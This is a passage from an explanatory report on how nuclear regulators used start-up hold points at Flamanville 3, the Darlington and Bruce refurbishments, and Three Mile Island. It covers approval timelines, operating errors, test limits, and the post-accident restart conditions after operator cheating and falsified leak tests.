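Power rose above 25% in April 2025, according to ASNR's report on that year. This was more than two months after the approval, because EDF had taken the reactor off the grid in February and did not reconnect it until April 19, initially at only 90 MW.

During the stop, EDF worked on a cooling system and the turbine generator, and adjusted the turbine's rotor bearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2025). EDF said that it assesses more than 1,500 safety criteria during a first start-up, which can require several planned stops or unexpected adjustments. The January approval could hardly have prevented the stop, because ASNR had looked mainly at the core and its protection, and a turbine bearing that needs adjusting mostly affects the operator's output and budget.

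By August the reactor was off the grid again, and EDF had moved its target for full power from the summer to the end of autumn. ASNR identifies two main equipment faults during the year. Valves leaked on the primary circuit, which carries water through the reactor, and EDF repaired them. Some heat exchangers also clogged after EDF had stored them in unsuitable conditions. ASNR sent inspectors for both problems and found that EDF had the work well under control.

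### The 80% approval

The second request during power ascension had a broader scope. By 80%, EDF would have completed most of the test programme, and ASN wanted to use the results to check the plant as a whole against its safety case. EDF had to submit:

- the test results, its reservations about them, and the opinion of its internal reviewers on the core physics tests;
- the temporary devices in place, any significant modifications since the licence, and the tests still to be run or analysed;
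- all uncorrected deviations in safety-related equipment, with a justification and a deadline for each.

EDF had to send a first version of this file after the tests at 60% power and update it after those at 80%. The regulator could therefore start reviewing most of the evidence while EDF was still raising the reactor's power. This arrangement shortens the final wait and still lets the regulator refuse.

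The results covered several deliberate disturbances. Crews shut down the reactor from power and tripped the turbine. They also tested islanding, in which the plant disconnects from the grid but keeps generating electricity for its own equipment. Like the load cut at Watts Bar 2, this tests whether the reactor can settle at a lower output without tripping. In another test, crews cut off all external power supplies, which a plant must withstand using its own emergency generators. ASNR held a dedicated inspection for that test. In its report on 2024, ASN had already told EDF to stay vigilant about how well its staff had mastered the emergency generators. ASNR judged all these tests satisfactory.

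EDF sent its request on December 2, 2025, revised it on December 8 and added to it on December 11. ASNR agreed on December 12. The reasons in its *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) are almost word for word those it gave in January. World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* (2025) quotes a fuller statement that mentions the islanding and shutdown tests, the inspections and the reported events. The reactor reached full power at 11:37 on December 14, generating 1,669 MW before the plant's own consumption, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025).

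The same official, deputy director general of ASN and later of ASNR, signed all three approvals on behalf of the president. The regulator's five-member board had signed the licence, so the board set the conditions and an official decided whether EDF had met them. This arrangement made a decision possible within days. EDF could have challenged any of these decisions within two months before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

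### Operating errors and the limits of testing

ASN reports that EDF declared a large number of significant safety events at Flamanville 3 after receiving the licence in 2024, and that about a third of them reached level 1 on the international scale, which runs up to 7 for the worst accidents. Most of the events had human or organisational causes, and few came from failed equipment. Staff were still learning to run the reactor, and the site was changing from a construction project into an operating plant. Staff noticed many of the errors immediately and quickly corrected them.

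ASN nevertheless concluded from the first months that EDF needed better control of its operations. The number of events fell in 2025 but remained high compared with plants already in service. Most involved operating crews failing to follow the operating specifications, often because they had lost track of how the plant was configured. Others involved badly applied rules for periodic tests and incomplete risk analysis before work on the control system. ASNR inspectors also found weaknesses in EDF's emergency preparations and its handling of deviations.

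Operating errors, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, were the most common kind of problem at Flamanville 3, and they can happen even when the core matches every prediction. Test results alone would have missed them, but ASNR also took operating events into account in its 25% and 80% decisions. EDF's procedures stated in advance what counted as a failure in the core tests, but there was no published threshold for how many operating errors were too many. ASNR therefore had to use its judgement, and it decided that EDF's corrective actions were good enough for start-up to continue.

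ASN's inspectors spent relatively little time on the start-up phase. ASN reports the equivalent of nine days of inspection for that phase in 2024, after 18 days earlier that year and nearly 600 inspections during construction. The hold points relied heavily on EDF's own documents and on what ASN already knew about the plant.

### What Taishan added

Flamanville 3 was the fourth EPR to start, after two at Taishan in China and one at Olkiluoto in Finland. At the first EPRs, the flow of water entering the core had fluctuated. EDF included the fluctuations in Flamanville's safety case before ASN granted the licence, and ASN accepted that EDF's measures compensated for them well enough for the reactor to operate safely. But ASN also wanted EDF to remove the cause, so the licence requires EDF to submit, by the end of 2026, a detailed design for a device to limit the fluctuations and a schedule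 for installing it.

EDF must also send the regulator a yearly summary of the main problems at foreign EPRs and its plans to avoid repeating them, and report any significant event abroad as soon as possible. EDF has unusually good access to this information because it owns 30% of the company that runs Taishan. ASN also got information from regular meetings with the Chinese, Finnish and British regulators.

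A second lesson from Taishan concerned the fuel. In 2021, radiation levels rose in the cooling circuit of Taishan 1, which had been in commercial operation since 2018 and was in its second production cycle. China's environment ministry estimated that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Nuclear Engineering International (2025) reports, citing the newspaper Ouest-France, that EDF therefore decided to use reinforced fuel at Flamanville after the first long shutdown. On September 2, 2026, ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-045697* (2026) authorised changes to the plant and its operating rules related to renewing the fuel.

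Flamanville's start-up tests could not have found this problem, because they lasted months and the damage appears only after years of operation. Operators can learn about such damage from an older reactor of the same design, but only if its owner reports faults that it might prefer to keep quiet. For the first plant of a design, there is no older reactor to provide this evidence.

### How much time the approvals took

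The regulator's own documents date each request and each decision:

| Step | Request | Last addition | Approval | Days from request | Days from last addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criticality | Aug 30, 2024 | none | Sept 2, 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 25% | Jan 21, 2025 | Jan 29, 2025 | Jan 31, 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| Above 80% | Dec 2, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 | Dec 12, 2025 | 10 | 1 |

The dates for the 25% power approval come from ASNR's public notice. The decision cites only a letter of January 28, which would make the wait three days.

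Flamanville 3 took 467 days to go from first criticality to full power, and EDF had a request pending for 20 of those days, or about 4%. The actual delay was probably shorter, because EDF was still adding to its evidence for most of those 20 days and crews could keep testing below the hold point. The ten days in January may have caused almost no delay, since EDF shut the reactor down for repairs soon afterwards and did not use the approval until April.

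The count could also miss some waiting if EDF spent extra time preparing files or delayed a request until it was sure of the answer. Particle.news' *French Regulator Clears Flamanville EPR to Exceed 80% Power* says that EDF reported reaching 80% in mid-November. Attributing every day from November 15 to December 12 to the approval process, including days when crews were running tests, would raise the total to about 37 days, or 8%.

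Repairs took much longer than the approvals. The stop that ended on April 19 lasted between 50 and 77 days, depending on when in February it began. A second stop lasted several months, according to Révolution Énergétique's *L’EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d’exploitation* (2026). When ASN granted the licence, EDF hoped to reach full power by the end of 2024, as AFP's *France's next-gen nuclear reactor gets green light* (2024) reported. EDF missed that date by almost a year, and the approvals can explain only a few weeks of the delay.

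Holding a reactor at high power also costs less than keeping it shut down. A 1,600 MW reactor held at 80% for ten days produces about 77,000 megawatt-hours less than it would at full power, worth $3.8 million at the illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour used earlier. The loss would be five times as large if the reactor were shut down for those ten days.

EDF had separately accepted an 80% power limit while it adjusted how the plant controls the average temperature of its cooling water. On April 15, 2025, it asked to remove this limit, and ASNR agreed 27 days later in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-028804* (2025). The wait did not delay the start-up, because the reactor was months away from 80% at the time and EDF still needed the December approval to go past it.

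The quick hold-point approvals depended on a licence that ASN took 35 months to grant, so judging French regulation by the hold points alone would be misleading. It is hard to say how much of that time was due to the regulator, because EDF was still repairing welds in 2022 and updated its application nine times, the last time a week before ASN granted the licence. The regulator agreed to all three later requests, so Flamanville shows that a hold point can be quick when the answer is yes. It doesn't show what the consequences of a refusal would be, or how much more carefully EDF prepared because a refusal was possible.

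### The first long outage

The reactor ran at full power for less than a month before a storm stopped it in early January 2026. EDF reconnected it on February 9, according to ПРАЙМ's *Атомный реактор на АЭС "Фламанвиль" запустили спустя месяц после остановки* (2026), a Russian news agency report based on Le Figaro. EDF then declared the start-up tests finished, about a year and a half after the first chain reaction.

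EDF scheduled the reactor's first full inspection and refuelling outage to begin on September 26, 2026, and last 350 days. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* describes a programme of 20,000 tasks for about 2,500 people, costing several hundred million euros. By then the reactor had produced 9.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, and had passed its 2026 output target on September 3.

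The largest job is replacing the lid of the reactor vessel. Parts of its steel contain too much carbon, which reduces the steel's mechanical strength. The defect became known in 2015, and ASN let the reactor start with the old lid on condition that EDF replaced it at this outage. The licence also sets deadlines for replacing two safety valve bodies and some heat exchangers that performed worse than expected in tests. ASN was willing to let the reactor run with known defects for a limited time, as long as EDF could justify it.

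Such deadlines can slip. ASN had already postponed the one for the lid, and EDF has asked ASNR to let it delay some pressure equipment checks planned for the outage, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Réacteur nucléaire EPR de Flamanville*. If the work stays on schedule, the reactor will be ready to restart in September 2027. EDF then has six months to send ASNR its final start-up report, which would arrive more than two years after the reactor first reached full power.

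## Darlington and Bruce: four hold points for restarting a rebuilt reactor

Ontario Power Generation (OPG) has rebuilt four reactors at Darlington, east of Toronto. To restart each one, it needed consent from the national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), four times: before loading fuel, before leaving a locked condition called the guaranteed shutdown state, before exceeding 1% of full power, and before exceeding 35%. Bruce Power, a private company, needs the same four consents for each of the six reactors it is rebuilding on Lake Huron. The CNSC describes these hold points in *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*.

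Unlike Watts Bar 2 and Flamanville 3, which were starting for the first time, the Darlington reactors had run since the early 1990s. OPG shut each of them down for roughly three years to replace worn parts. They are CANDU reactors, a Canadian design in which the fuel lies in horizontal tubes, called channels, that cross a tank of heavy water. This water, the moderator, slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. A separate circuit of heavy water runs through the channels and carries the heat away. According to Nuclear Engineering International, OPG replaced 1,920 channels and 3,840 of the feeder pipes that connect them to the cooling circuit, or 480 channels and 960 pipes per reactor. Because the channels and fuel were new, OPG could no longer assume that a core would behave as it had before the shutdown.

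The CNSC sets out the testing it expects in *REGDOC-2.3.1, Conduct of Licensed Activities*, which covers new reactors and, with adjustments, rebuilt ones. How much testing a system needs before fuel loading depends on what happened to it during the outage. If it kept running throughout, crews only have to remove any temporary changes. If crews shut it down or took it apart, they may need to test that they restored it correctly, and anything new or modified needs commissioning. From fuel loading to full power, the programme should be "similar, if not identical" to that for a new reactor.

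### The guaranteed shutdown state

In an ordinary shutdown, neutron-absorbing rods hold the reactor below criticality, and an operator can restart it by pulling them out. In the guaranteed shutdown state, the reactor has to stay subcritical even if equipment fails or somebody makes a mistake, so operators add a large surplus of absorber and then physically secure whatever could remove it.

In a CANDU reactor, they commonly do this by dissolving gadolinium, a very strong neutron absorber, in the moderator. They then isolate and lock the purification equipment that could remove it. They can also drain the moderator, because a CANDU core cannot sustain a chain reaction without it.

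To leave this state, the crew undoes the locks and passes the moderator through purification columns that slowly remove the gadolinium. Suppose, for illustration, that each part per million of gadolinium lowers reactivity by 2,500 pcm. Removing a quarter of a part per million would then add 625 pcm, which is nearly equal to the fraction of delayed neutrons that makes a reactor controllable. The crew therefore removes the gadolinium in small steps as the core nears criticality. The second hold point comes before the crew undoes the locks, while a single error still cannot start the reactor.

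### What the operator must show in each phase

The CNSC divides commissioning into at least four phases. At Darlington and Bruce, the first three phases lead up to the first three hold points, and the 35% hold point comes during the fourth.

In Phase A, before fuel loading, the operator tests the systems that will keep the fuel safe in the core and the machines that handle the fuel. For a CANDU reactor, this includes checking the moderator system for leaks and testing the system that adds liquid absorber. Electrical supplies, compressed air and cooling water must work before crews test the equipment that depends on them. Crews may also measure coolant flow with dummy fuel in the channels. By the end of the phase, emergency arrangements must be in place and tested, and operating staff should already be trying out their procedures.

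Phase B covers fuel loading and tests of the subcritical core. Like the IAEA, the CNSC advises stopping loading when measurements differ from predictions, and it requires staff to define beforehand how large a difference they will accept. A certified member of the operating organisation must supervise the loading.

The shutdown systems must also be available before the reactor enters any state in which it might need them. But some of their functions can be tested fully only when the reactor is running. The CNSC advises operators to make up for the missing evidence with partial tests, extra analysis or a wire-by-wire check, and to run the full test at the first opportunity. Other phase B tests cover the secondary control room, from which staff can control the plant if they have to leave the main one, and leaks from the containment building.

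In phase C, the crew starts the chain reaction and tests the core at low power. The physics tests resemble those at Watts Bar 2, but the crew measures how the temperature of the moderator, as well as that of the coolant, affects reactivity. Normal detectors may not register such low power, so the crew may need to install special start-up instruments and connect them to the shutdown system. Staff also survey radiation levels around the plant to check the shielding. The core's performance must comply fully with the safety analysis report before the crew raises power further.

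Phase D is the rise to full power. Many of its tests resemble those at Watts Bar 2, and crews again disturb the plant deliberately, for example by stopping coolant pumps or making a control computer fail. The CNSC must approve the intervals at which the high-power tests take place. After each test, the operator must review whether its operating limits are still adequate.

The CNSC advises against changing an acceptance criterion, especially one linked to safety, during a test. When a result misses its criterion, the operator should assess what the discrepancy means for earlier and later tests and get the necessary approvals before testing further. It may repeat the test, alter the design, or update the safety analysis. The operator can therefore resolve a failed test without repairing anything, as at Watts Bar 2, but at Darlington it then has to satisfy the CNSC at the next hold point.

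### What the operator files and who decides

At each hold point, OPG sends the CNSC a written request together with a file called a completion assurance document. Under the CNSC's guidance, the request should confirm that:

- the operator has met all its commitments for the phase;
- every system needed for safe operation beyond the hold point is available;
- staff have checked the operating procedures and shown that they work;
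- training is complete and staff are qualified;
- the operator has dealt with all defects and unexpected results.

Two of these five items concern people and procedures. At Flamanville 3, operating errors caused most of the safety events, so a request limited to equipment and physics would miss a common source of trouble. But a training record shows only that staff completed the training, and they may still make mistakes.

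OPG and CNSC staff agree on a separate protocol for each reactor that lists what OPG must deliver and when. The CNSC may witness any test it chooses, and the operator must tell it when the test will happen. Inspectors based at the plant work with specialists in Ottawa, and their findings contribute to the staff's recommendation, according to the CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*.

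The Commission itself is a tribunal whose members are appointed by the federal government. It granted the Darlington licence and set the conditions for the restart. Licence condition 15.4 requires OPG to get consent from the Commission "or a person authorized by the Commission". The Commission has authorized one official, the Executive Vice-President and Chief Regulatory Operations Officer. The French regulator divided the decisions on Flamanville 3 similarly.

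The authority belongs to whoever holds the post. Ramzi Jammal held it for most of the Darlington restarts, but Owen-Whitred signed the first consent for Darlington 1 as acting office-holder (*Darlington NGS*, 2024). Anyone can therefore see who made the decision, but the published reasons give little detail. Each letter states that OPG has met all the prerequisites and cites a staff assessment, without summarising the test results or identifying which ones caused difficulty.

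### Darlington 1 from empty core to full power

OPG took Darlington 1 off the grid in February 2022, as World Nuclear News' *OPG wraps up Darlington 1 refurbishment early* reports. It was ready for fuel a little over two years later. The consent letters give these dates for 2024:

| Hold point | OPG's request | Staff assessment | Consent | Days from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Apr 25 | Apr 28 | Apr 29 | 4 |
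| Leaving guaranteed shutdown | Sept 6 | Sept 12 | Sept 12 | 6 |
| Above 1% | Oct 7 | Oct 10 | Oct 10 | 3 |
| Above 35% | Nov 11 | Nov 14 | on or soon after Nov 14 | at least 3 |

Loading the fuel and testing the subcritical plant took most of the time, with more than four months between the first consent and the second. Jammal gave the second consent in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (2024), which allowed OPG to restart the reactor at low power. The third consent followed 28 days later in Jammal's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2024) and allowed OPG to run tests at up to 35% power. Staff finished their assessment for the last hold point after another 35 days.

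The process took 203 days from the first request to the last staff assessment, and OPG had a request pending for about 16 of them, or 8%. The share at Flamanville 3 was smaller, at 4%, only because the Canadian restart was much quicker. Staff could answer within days because they had agreed on the prerequisites with OPG beforehand and had inspected the work throughout. In two of the four cases, the official consented on the day of the staff assessment.

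Darlington 3 and Darlington 4 went through the same process:

| Hold point | Darlington 3 | Darlington 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Nov 28, 2022 | Aug 28, 2025 |
| Leaving guaranteed shutdown | May 20, 2023 | Jan 19, 2026 |
| Above 1% | June 19, 2023 | Feb 16, 2026 |
| Above 35% | July 8, 2023 | Mar 7, 2026 |

For unit 3, the first date comes from NucNet's *OPG To Begin Fuel Loading After Completion Of Darlington 3 Refurbishment* (2022) and the second from World Nuclear News' *Refurbished Candus make headway towards restart*. Its other two dates are those of the CNSC's 2023 replies to OPG on Regulatory Hold Points 3 and 4. The unit 4 dates are those of the CNSC's replies on Regulatory Hold Point 1 (2025) and Regulatory Hold Points 2, 3 and 4 (all 2026).

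The last decision came 49 days after permission to restart for unit 3, about 63 days after for unit 1 and 47 days after for unit 4. The letters of May 20 and July 8, 2023, and March 7, 2026, were all dated on Saturdays, and staff completed their first assessment for unit 1 on a Sunday. Evidently the CNSC was fitting its decisions around OPG's schedule. That avoids delay, but it could put pressure on staff who want another week to look at a result.

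Consent can also come with further work. In its letter on the third hold point at unit 4, the CNSC opened a new action item, a numbered issue that it follows up with the operator. It replied to OPG on the final hold point 19 days later.

Darlington 2 was the first of the four units to restart, and the CNSC released its fourth hold point on May 13, 2020 (CNSC, 2020). Scott Luft, who writes about the electricity sector, said that unit 2 returned to full operation within two months of the release of its second hold point (INsauga, *Darlington Unit 3 in Clarington nearing re-start with refurbishment ahead of schedule*). OPG's later restarts took about as long, so practice does not seem to have shortened the final stage much.

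Bruce Power received permission to load fuel at Bruce 6 on May 10, 2023. It loaded 5,760 fuel bundles, compared with 6,240 at Darlington 3. The CNSC had removed all four hold points by September 9, after at most 122 days. The same steps took 222 days at Darlington 3 and about 199 at Darlington 1. All three reactors had the same number of hold points, so the difference must come mainly from the work done between hold points.

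### Why the last hold point is at 35%

The CNSC's public description of the hold points gives no reason for choosing 35%. Under REGDOC-2.3.1, the CNSC and the operator generally agree on hold points case by case and write them into the licence. The CNSC may ask for more than one as power rises, depending on the test programme and what each stage can reveal about safety.

The list of tests suggests why there is a hold point at 35% power. Many of the lower-power tests involve equipment that is used little or not at all at 1%. They include running up the turbine generator, connecting it to the grid and checking how much steam the discharge valves can release. At 35%, the reactor produces enough steam for these tests. The higher-power tests include checking whether the coolant boils in the channels and cutting off the plant's outside electricity supply. A hold point between the two groups lets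 the CNSC see how the reactor, turbine and control systems work together before the most demanding tests begin.

Heat gives another reason to stop there. Darlington 1 produces 875 MW of electricity, and therefore roughly 2,700 MW of heat. With the 6.5% rule for decay heat just after a trip, the levels compare like this:

| Reactor power | Heat from fission | Decay heat just after a trip |
|---|---|---|
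| 1% | 27 MW | up to 1.8 MW |
| 35% | 945 MW | up to 61 MW |
| 100% | 2,700 MW | up to 176 MW |

The decay heat would be lower in a core full of new fuel, but going from 1% to 35% is still a large step, and the reactor needs most of its normal cooling equipment above 1%. The heat can almost triple again after the last consent.

OPG does not need another consent between 35% and 100% power. The CNSC monitors the high-power tests against the conditions in REGDOC-2.3.1, and OPG must confirm that it has completed them and that the reactor can run steadily at full power. OPG then files another document on the work done between 35% and 100%. The CNSC can intervene if it sees a problem, but OPG does not have to wait for its response. Compared with the French hold point at 80%, the Canadian system depends more on checks of the plant's condition before and just after restart, and relies on inspection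 to catch faults that appear only near full power.

### The operators' objections

The operators had resisted parts of this system when the CNSC drafted its guide, *REGDOC-2.3.1*. The published comments include 133 on the first commissioning draft, which was open for consultation from November 2013 to February 2014, and many more on later versions.

OPG, Bruce Power and the reactor developer Atomic Energy of Canada Limited argued that regulators should not approve individual tests. They said inspectors might not know the exact state of the reactor when a test began, and a regulator that approved a test would share responsibility if it went wrong. They asked who would then bear the financial penalty and the reputational damage. The CNSC removed the wording about approving those tests and replied that any approvals it required would be in the licence. The operator would remain responsible for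 safe operation and for any penalties.

The companies objected similarly to the CNSC approving acceptance criteria. They warned that the CNSC's involvement would cause delays, since some tests depend heavily on timing, and would compromise its independence. The CNSC changed "approval" to "acceptance", which it wanted to keep as an option for important criteria, such as those for approaching criticality. It said that it would identify these few criteria before testing began. The new word may matter legally, but operators still need the CNSC to agree to those criteria.

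The CNSC made a larger concession on changes to test procedures. Its draft had asked operators to tell it about major changes in advance. The companies pointed out that a new plant might need thousands of tests and the paperwork could distract inspectors from more important matters. The CNSC dropped the sentence and said it would review changes at the hold points. This reduced daily reporting but made the hold points more important, because a change that weakened a test might go unnoticed until the next one.

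In joint comments on the combined draft, industry then complained of "arbitrary hold points" that would stop work at critical times, sometimes with little effect on safety. It also argued that CNSC staff would be too busy with the information they had requested to gather their own. The CNSC answered that hold points were a normal part of commissioning, and that it needed the operator's schedule to send inspectors in time and avoid causing delays.

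The Darlington dates mostly support the CNSC's position on delay. Suppose unit 1 lost a full day's output on each of the 16 days that OPG had a request pending. At the illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, the lost electricity would be worth about $17 million. The four-reactor project cost C$12.8 billion, or C$3.2 billion per reactor, so the loss would be less than 1% of the cost of rebuilding unit 1. This estimate leaves out the time OPG's staff spent preparing the files, which the letters do not record.

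The objection about responsibility is harder to dismiss. John Froats of the University of Ontario Institute of Technology, who sent some of the most detailed comments, thought the regulator should approve the overall programme, set clear hold points, and then inspect and audit, but not approve individual specifications. The final arrangement is close to this. The CNSC decides whether the operator may enter the next stage, while the operator writes most of the criteria and runs the tests.

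The companies also wanted the CNSC to limit the guide to new reactors. They said OPG had already spent four years on the Darlington project under earlier rules, and many systems would not change during the outage. The CNSC kept rebuilt reactors in the guide's scope, but said it would use the guide as guidance for existing plants and consider alternatives. The hold points at Darlington are binding because they are in OPG's licence.

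### The programme in 2026

OPG completed its ten-year project when Darlington 4 returned to service in 2026. World Nuclear News' *Darlington refurb completed ahead of schedule, under budget* reports that the work should keep the plant running until at least 2055. The CNSC granted the plant a 20-year operating licence in September 2025, the longest it has given a nuclear power plant.

The CNSC had removed all the hold points at Bruce 3 by June 2, 2026, and the reactor returned to full power. Bruce Power is now replacing the main components of Bruce 4 and expects to finish at the end of 2027. It planned to start on Bruce 5 in autumn 2026 and to complete the last of its six reactors, Bruce 8, in 2033.

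OPG also plans to rebuild four older reactors at Pickering. Nuclear Engineering International's *Darlington 4 back online* gives the approved budget as C$26.8 billion. The schedule called for OPG to take all four out of service by the end of September 2026 and start the refurbishment in January 2027. The first would return in 2031 and the last by 2034.

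## Three Mile Island: an accident after start-up testing, and a supervised restart

Three Mile Island 2, in Pennsylvania, had finished its start-up tests and entered commercial operation about three months before much of its core melted on March 28, 1979. The accident did not damage the neighboring unit 1, but the NRC kept that reactor shut until October 1985. The company that ran the plant was as much a reason for the long shutdown as the plant's machinery was.

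### What the start-up tests of unit 2 found

The NRC gave unit 2 its operating licence on February 8, 1978. The operator was Metropolitan Edison, part of General Public Utilities (GPU). GPU had planned a 120-day test programme, based on experience at unit 1, but testing took far longer. *Startup Test Program History and Delays* (1979), a report by GPU's service company (GPUSC) from nine weeks before the accident, traces the delays through the shift logs.

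The crew dropped the control rods, measured coolant flow, and tested the core at almost zero power, much as at Watts Bar 2. The low-power tests ran until mid-April, partly because the reactivity computer gave odd readings. A replacement computer gave the same readings, and staff eventually traced some of the trouble to a bad connector on a neutron detector cable.

On April 23, at 30% power, a spike in a neutron signal tripped the reactor. Relief valves on the steam lines then let out too much steam, which cooled the reactor so quickly that its pressure fell and the emergency injection system started. After weeks of tests on the valves, the crew removed all of them in June to replace them. GPUSC estimated that the valves alone added only 20 to 39 days to the programme, because other faults would have stopped testing anyway. These included weak supports on the steam lines and parts that might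 come loose inside the reactor.

The event most relevant to the accident happened on March 29, 1978, just after first criticality. A fuse blew in an electrical supply, the reactor tripped, and a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. The control room had no display of the valve's position. Engineers later added a light, but they connected it to the electrical signal that opened the valve, so it did not show whether the valve had moved.

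A year later, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped while unit 2 was near full power. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically, and the pressuriser relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Its indicator light went out because the opening signal had ended, so the operators thought the valve had closed. As coolant escaped and steam formed elsewhere in the circuit, the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a back-up valve to stop the leak.

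### Why the tests missed the danger

A test of the new light could reveal its design flaw only if the valve stuck instead of responding to its signal, and a valve that sticks occasionally may work perfectly during a few tests. If it sticks once in 50 openings, for example, ten openings have only an 18% chance of revealing the flaw.

The problem with operator training was even harder to find through start-up testing, because the crew in a planned test knows which disturbance is coming and has a procedure for it. During the accident, the operators had to work out what was wrong from misleading instruments.

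A very similar failure had already happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977, only weeks after the reactor first started up, a pressuriser relief valve stuck open. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at 9% power, and the fuel was undamaged. The incident is a good example of why operators start at low power, but the warning did not reach the crews at Three Mile Island.

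### The NRC's estimate for longer tests

After the accident, four groups, including the presidential commission that investigated it, independently suggested a broader start-up programme to search for unexpected behaviour. The NRC took up the idea in its TMI Action Plan, and the NRC's *Task I.G* sets out what the agency expected such tests to achieve and cost.

Its staff began with disturbances that were rare but likely to happen somewhere, such as all the main steam isolation valves closing at once. They estimated that about 270 had occurred in 565 reactor-years of American operation. At least four had produced a well-known surprise, including those at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. The staff guessed that the true number of surprises was about ten and that they would be half as common in the future, or about one per hundred reactor-years. They assumed that one surprise in ten would damage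 a core, and one in a hundred would melt the core and release significant radioactivity.

They then assumed that longer tests would find and correct 50% of the problems. Across 57 plants, this would avoid a total radiation dose of about 25,800 man-rem, a unit that adds together the doses of everyone exposed. The tests would take an average of two weeks per plant. With replacement electricity at $300,000 a day, they would cost $4.2 million per plant and about $240 million in total, including the NRC's own costs.

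The average benefit was therefore about 108 man-rem per million dollars, but it depended heavily on the type of reactor. Dividing the NRC totals by the number of plants gives:

| | Pressurised water reactors | Boiling water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 36 | 21 |
| Total dose avoided | 252 man-rem | 25,600 man-rem |
| Dose avoided per plant | 7 man-rem | about 1,200 man-rem |
| Dose avoided per $1 million of testing | about 1.7 man-rem | about 290 man-rem |

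Boiling water reactors, which make steam inside the reactor vessel, account for 99% of the estimated benefit. Three Mile Island 2 was a pressurised water reactor, so the calculation gives little support for longer tests at plants of that type.

The NRC offered no evidence for the 50% figure. Its staff admitted that their frequency estimates had no firm basis, and said the tests would be unnecessary if there were good grounds for estimating what they would find. The staff allowed for large errors in accident frequency, radiation dose and cost, which changed the result more than a hundredfold, but they did not vary the 50%. The estimated benefit would only double if the tests found every problem, and would fall to a tenth if they found 5%. The ordinary test programme at unit 2 is a reason to be cautious about the figure, because it revealed the missing valve display but the repair still misled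 the operators.

The estimate also left out the cost of cleaning up after an accident, which the staff put at $0.25 million per reactor-year. Ignoring interest, avoiding that cost would pay for two weeks of testing after about 17 years. The staff thought including it would raise the score significantly but not justify a higher priority.

The NRC gave the proposal medium priority and closed the item in October 1984, after adding requirements to its review plan and inspection manual. The agency also worried that operators might take shortcuts to avoid delaying commercial operation. According to NRC's *Task IV.F*, it promised to have its staff witness all start-up tests on all shifts at new plants, but the inspection programme it issued called for them to witness only portions of tests on all shifts.

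### Unit 1 and the order to stay shut

Unit 1 had operated commercially since 1974 and had just finished refuelling when the accident happened, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. On July 2, 1979, the NRC ordered Metropolitan Edison to keep the unit shut down. An American operator can normally demand a hearing before such an order takes effect, but the NRC made this one effective immediately. Because it did so, the agency was legally required to lift the order once it had adequately resolved the concerns behind it.

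The NRC's commissioners initially expected a licensing board, a panel that hears evidence, to reach a decision in just under a year. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) instead describes more than 155 days of hearings with 13 parties, and board decisions from August 1981 to May 1985. The board found the equipment and emergency plans acceptable in December 1981, subject to corrections. But a corrosive chemical had damaged the steam generators that year, and the long repairs caused some of the delay.

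Questions about the company arose again shortly before the board's first decision, when NRC staff reported that two senior operators might have cheated in their licence examinations. The board reopened the hearings and found that company staff had cheated, though nobody proved that managers had helped them.

Harold Hartman, a former operator at unit 2, also said that crews had manipulated leak tests before the accident and falsified or destroyed the records. These tests showed whether the reactor was losing more coolant than its licence allowed, and a bad result could force the company to shut it down. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others. A regulator that relies on a company's test results, as the NRC, ASNR and CNSC all do at start-up, has little protection against such falsification unless its inspectors watch the tests or examine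 the original data.

### Conditions on the organisation

GPU created a separate company, GPU Nuclear, which took over the licence from Metropolitan Edison in 1982. It later moved its president to non-nuclear work and appointed three outside directors to a safety committee with its own staff. In February 1985 the NRC made some of these changes binding. The company had to keep the outside directors and their committee. With named exceptions, people who had operated unit 2 before the accident could not hold responsible management or operating jobs at unit 1 without the commissioners' specific approval.

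After the cheating, the licensing board added four conditions on training:

- independent auditors would examine the programme during a two-year probation;
- instructors would have to meet set standards;
- training managers would make surprise checks in person;
- staff would routinely sample examination answers for signs of copying.

The technical conditions were much easier to check. For example, the NRC's (1984) table of restart items required emergency feedwater pumps to start automatically if both main feedwater pumps or all four reactor coolant pumps stopped. Crews could stop the coolant pumps during power ascension and see within moments whether the emergency pumps started.

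An organisational condition usually lacks such a test. Inspectors can confirm before restart that a safety committee exists, but they need months to see whether managers follow its advice. The licensing board accepted the same problem with operator training. It told the company to evaluate how trained operators performed at work, but let the company write the evaluation plan after restart because the operators first had to be running the reactor. The training audits would also continue after restart.

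### A power limit as probation

In January 1984, NRC staff proposed dealing with the same problem by initially limiting unit 1 to 25% power. Their memorandum listed four things that should inform any decision to go higher: completed investigations of management, a working safety committee, a staff report showing no major safety problems so far, and an evaluation of the company's quality checks. Three of the four concerned the organisation. The staff also wanted inspectors at the plant around the clock.

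The company argued that people would learn more about the plant at 40 to 45% power, and that its operators would gain more useful experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said the staff's aims were achievable at 5%, and that an accident at 25% could still release more radiation than the rules allowed. Two local opponents, Marjorie and Norman Aamodt, objected that inspectors could not replace trustworthy managers and trained operators.

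The Aamodts' objection is hard to answer. An operator that hides bad results can do so as easily at 25% power as at full power, and it knows that inspectors are watching especially closely during probation. A lower power limit would still have reduced the harm from an accident while the NRC learned more about the company.

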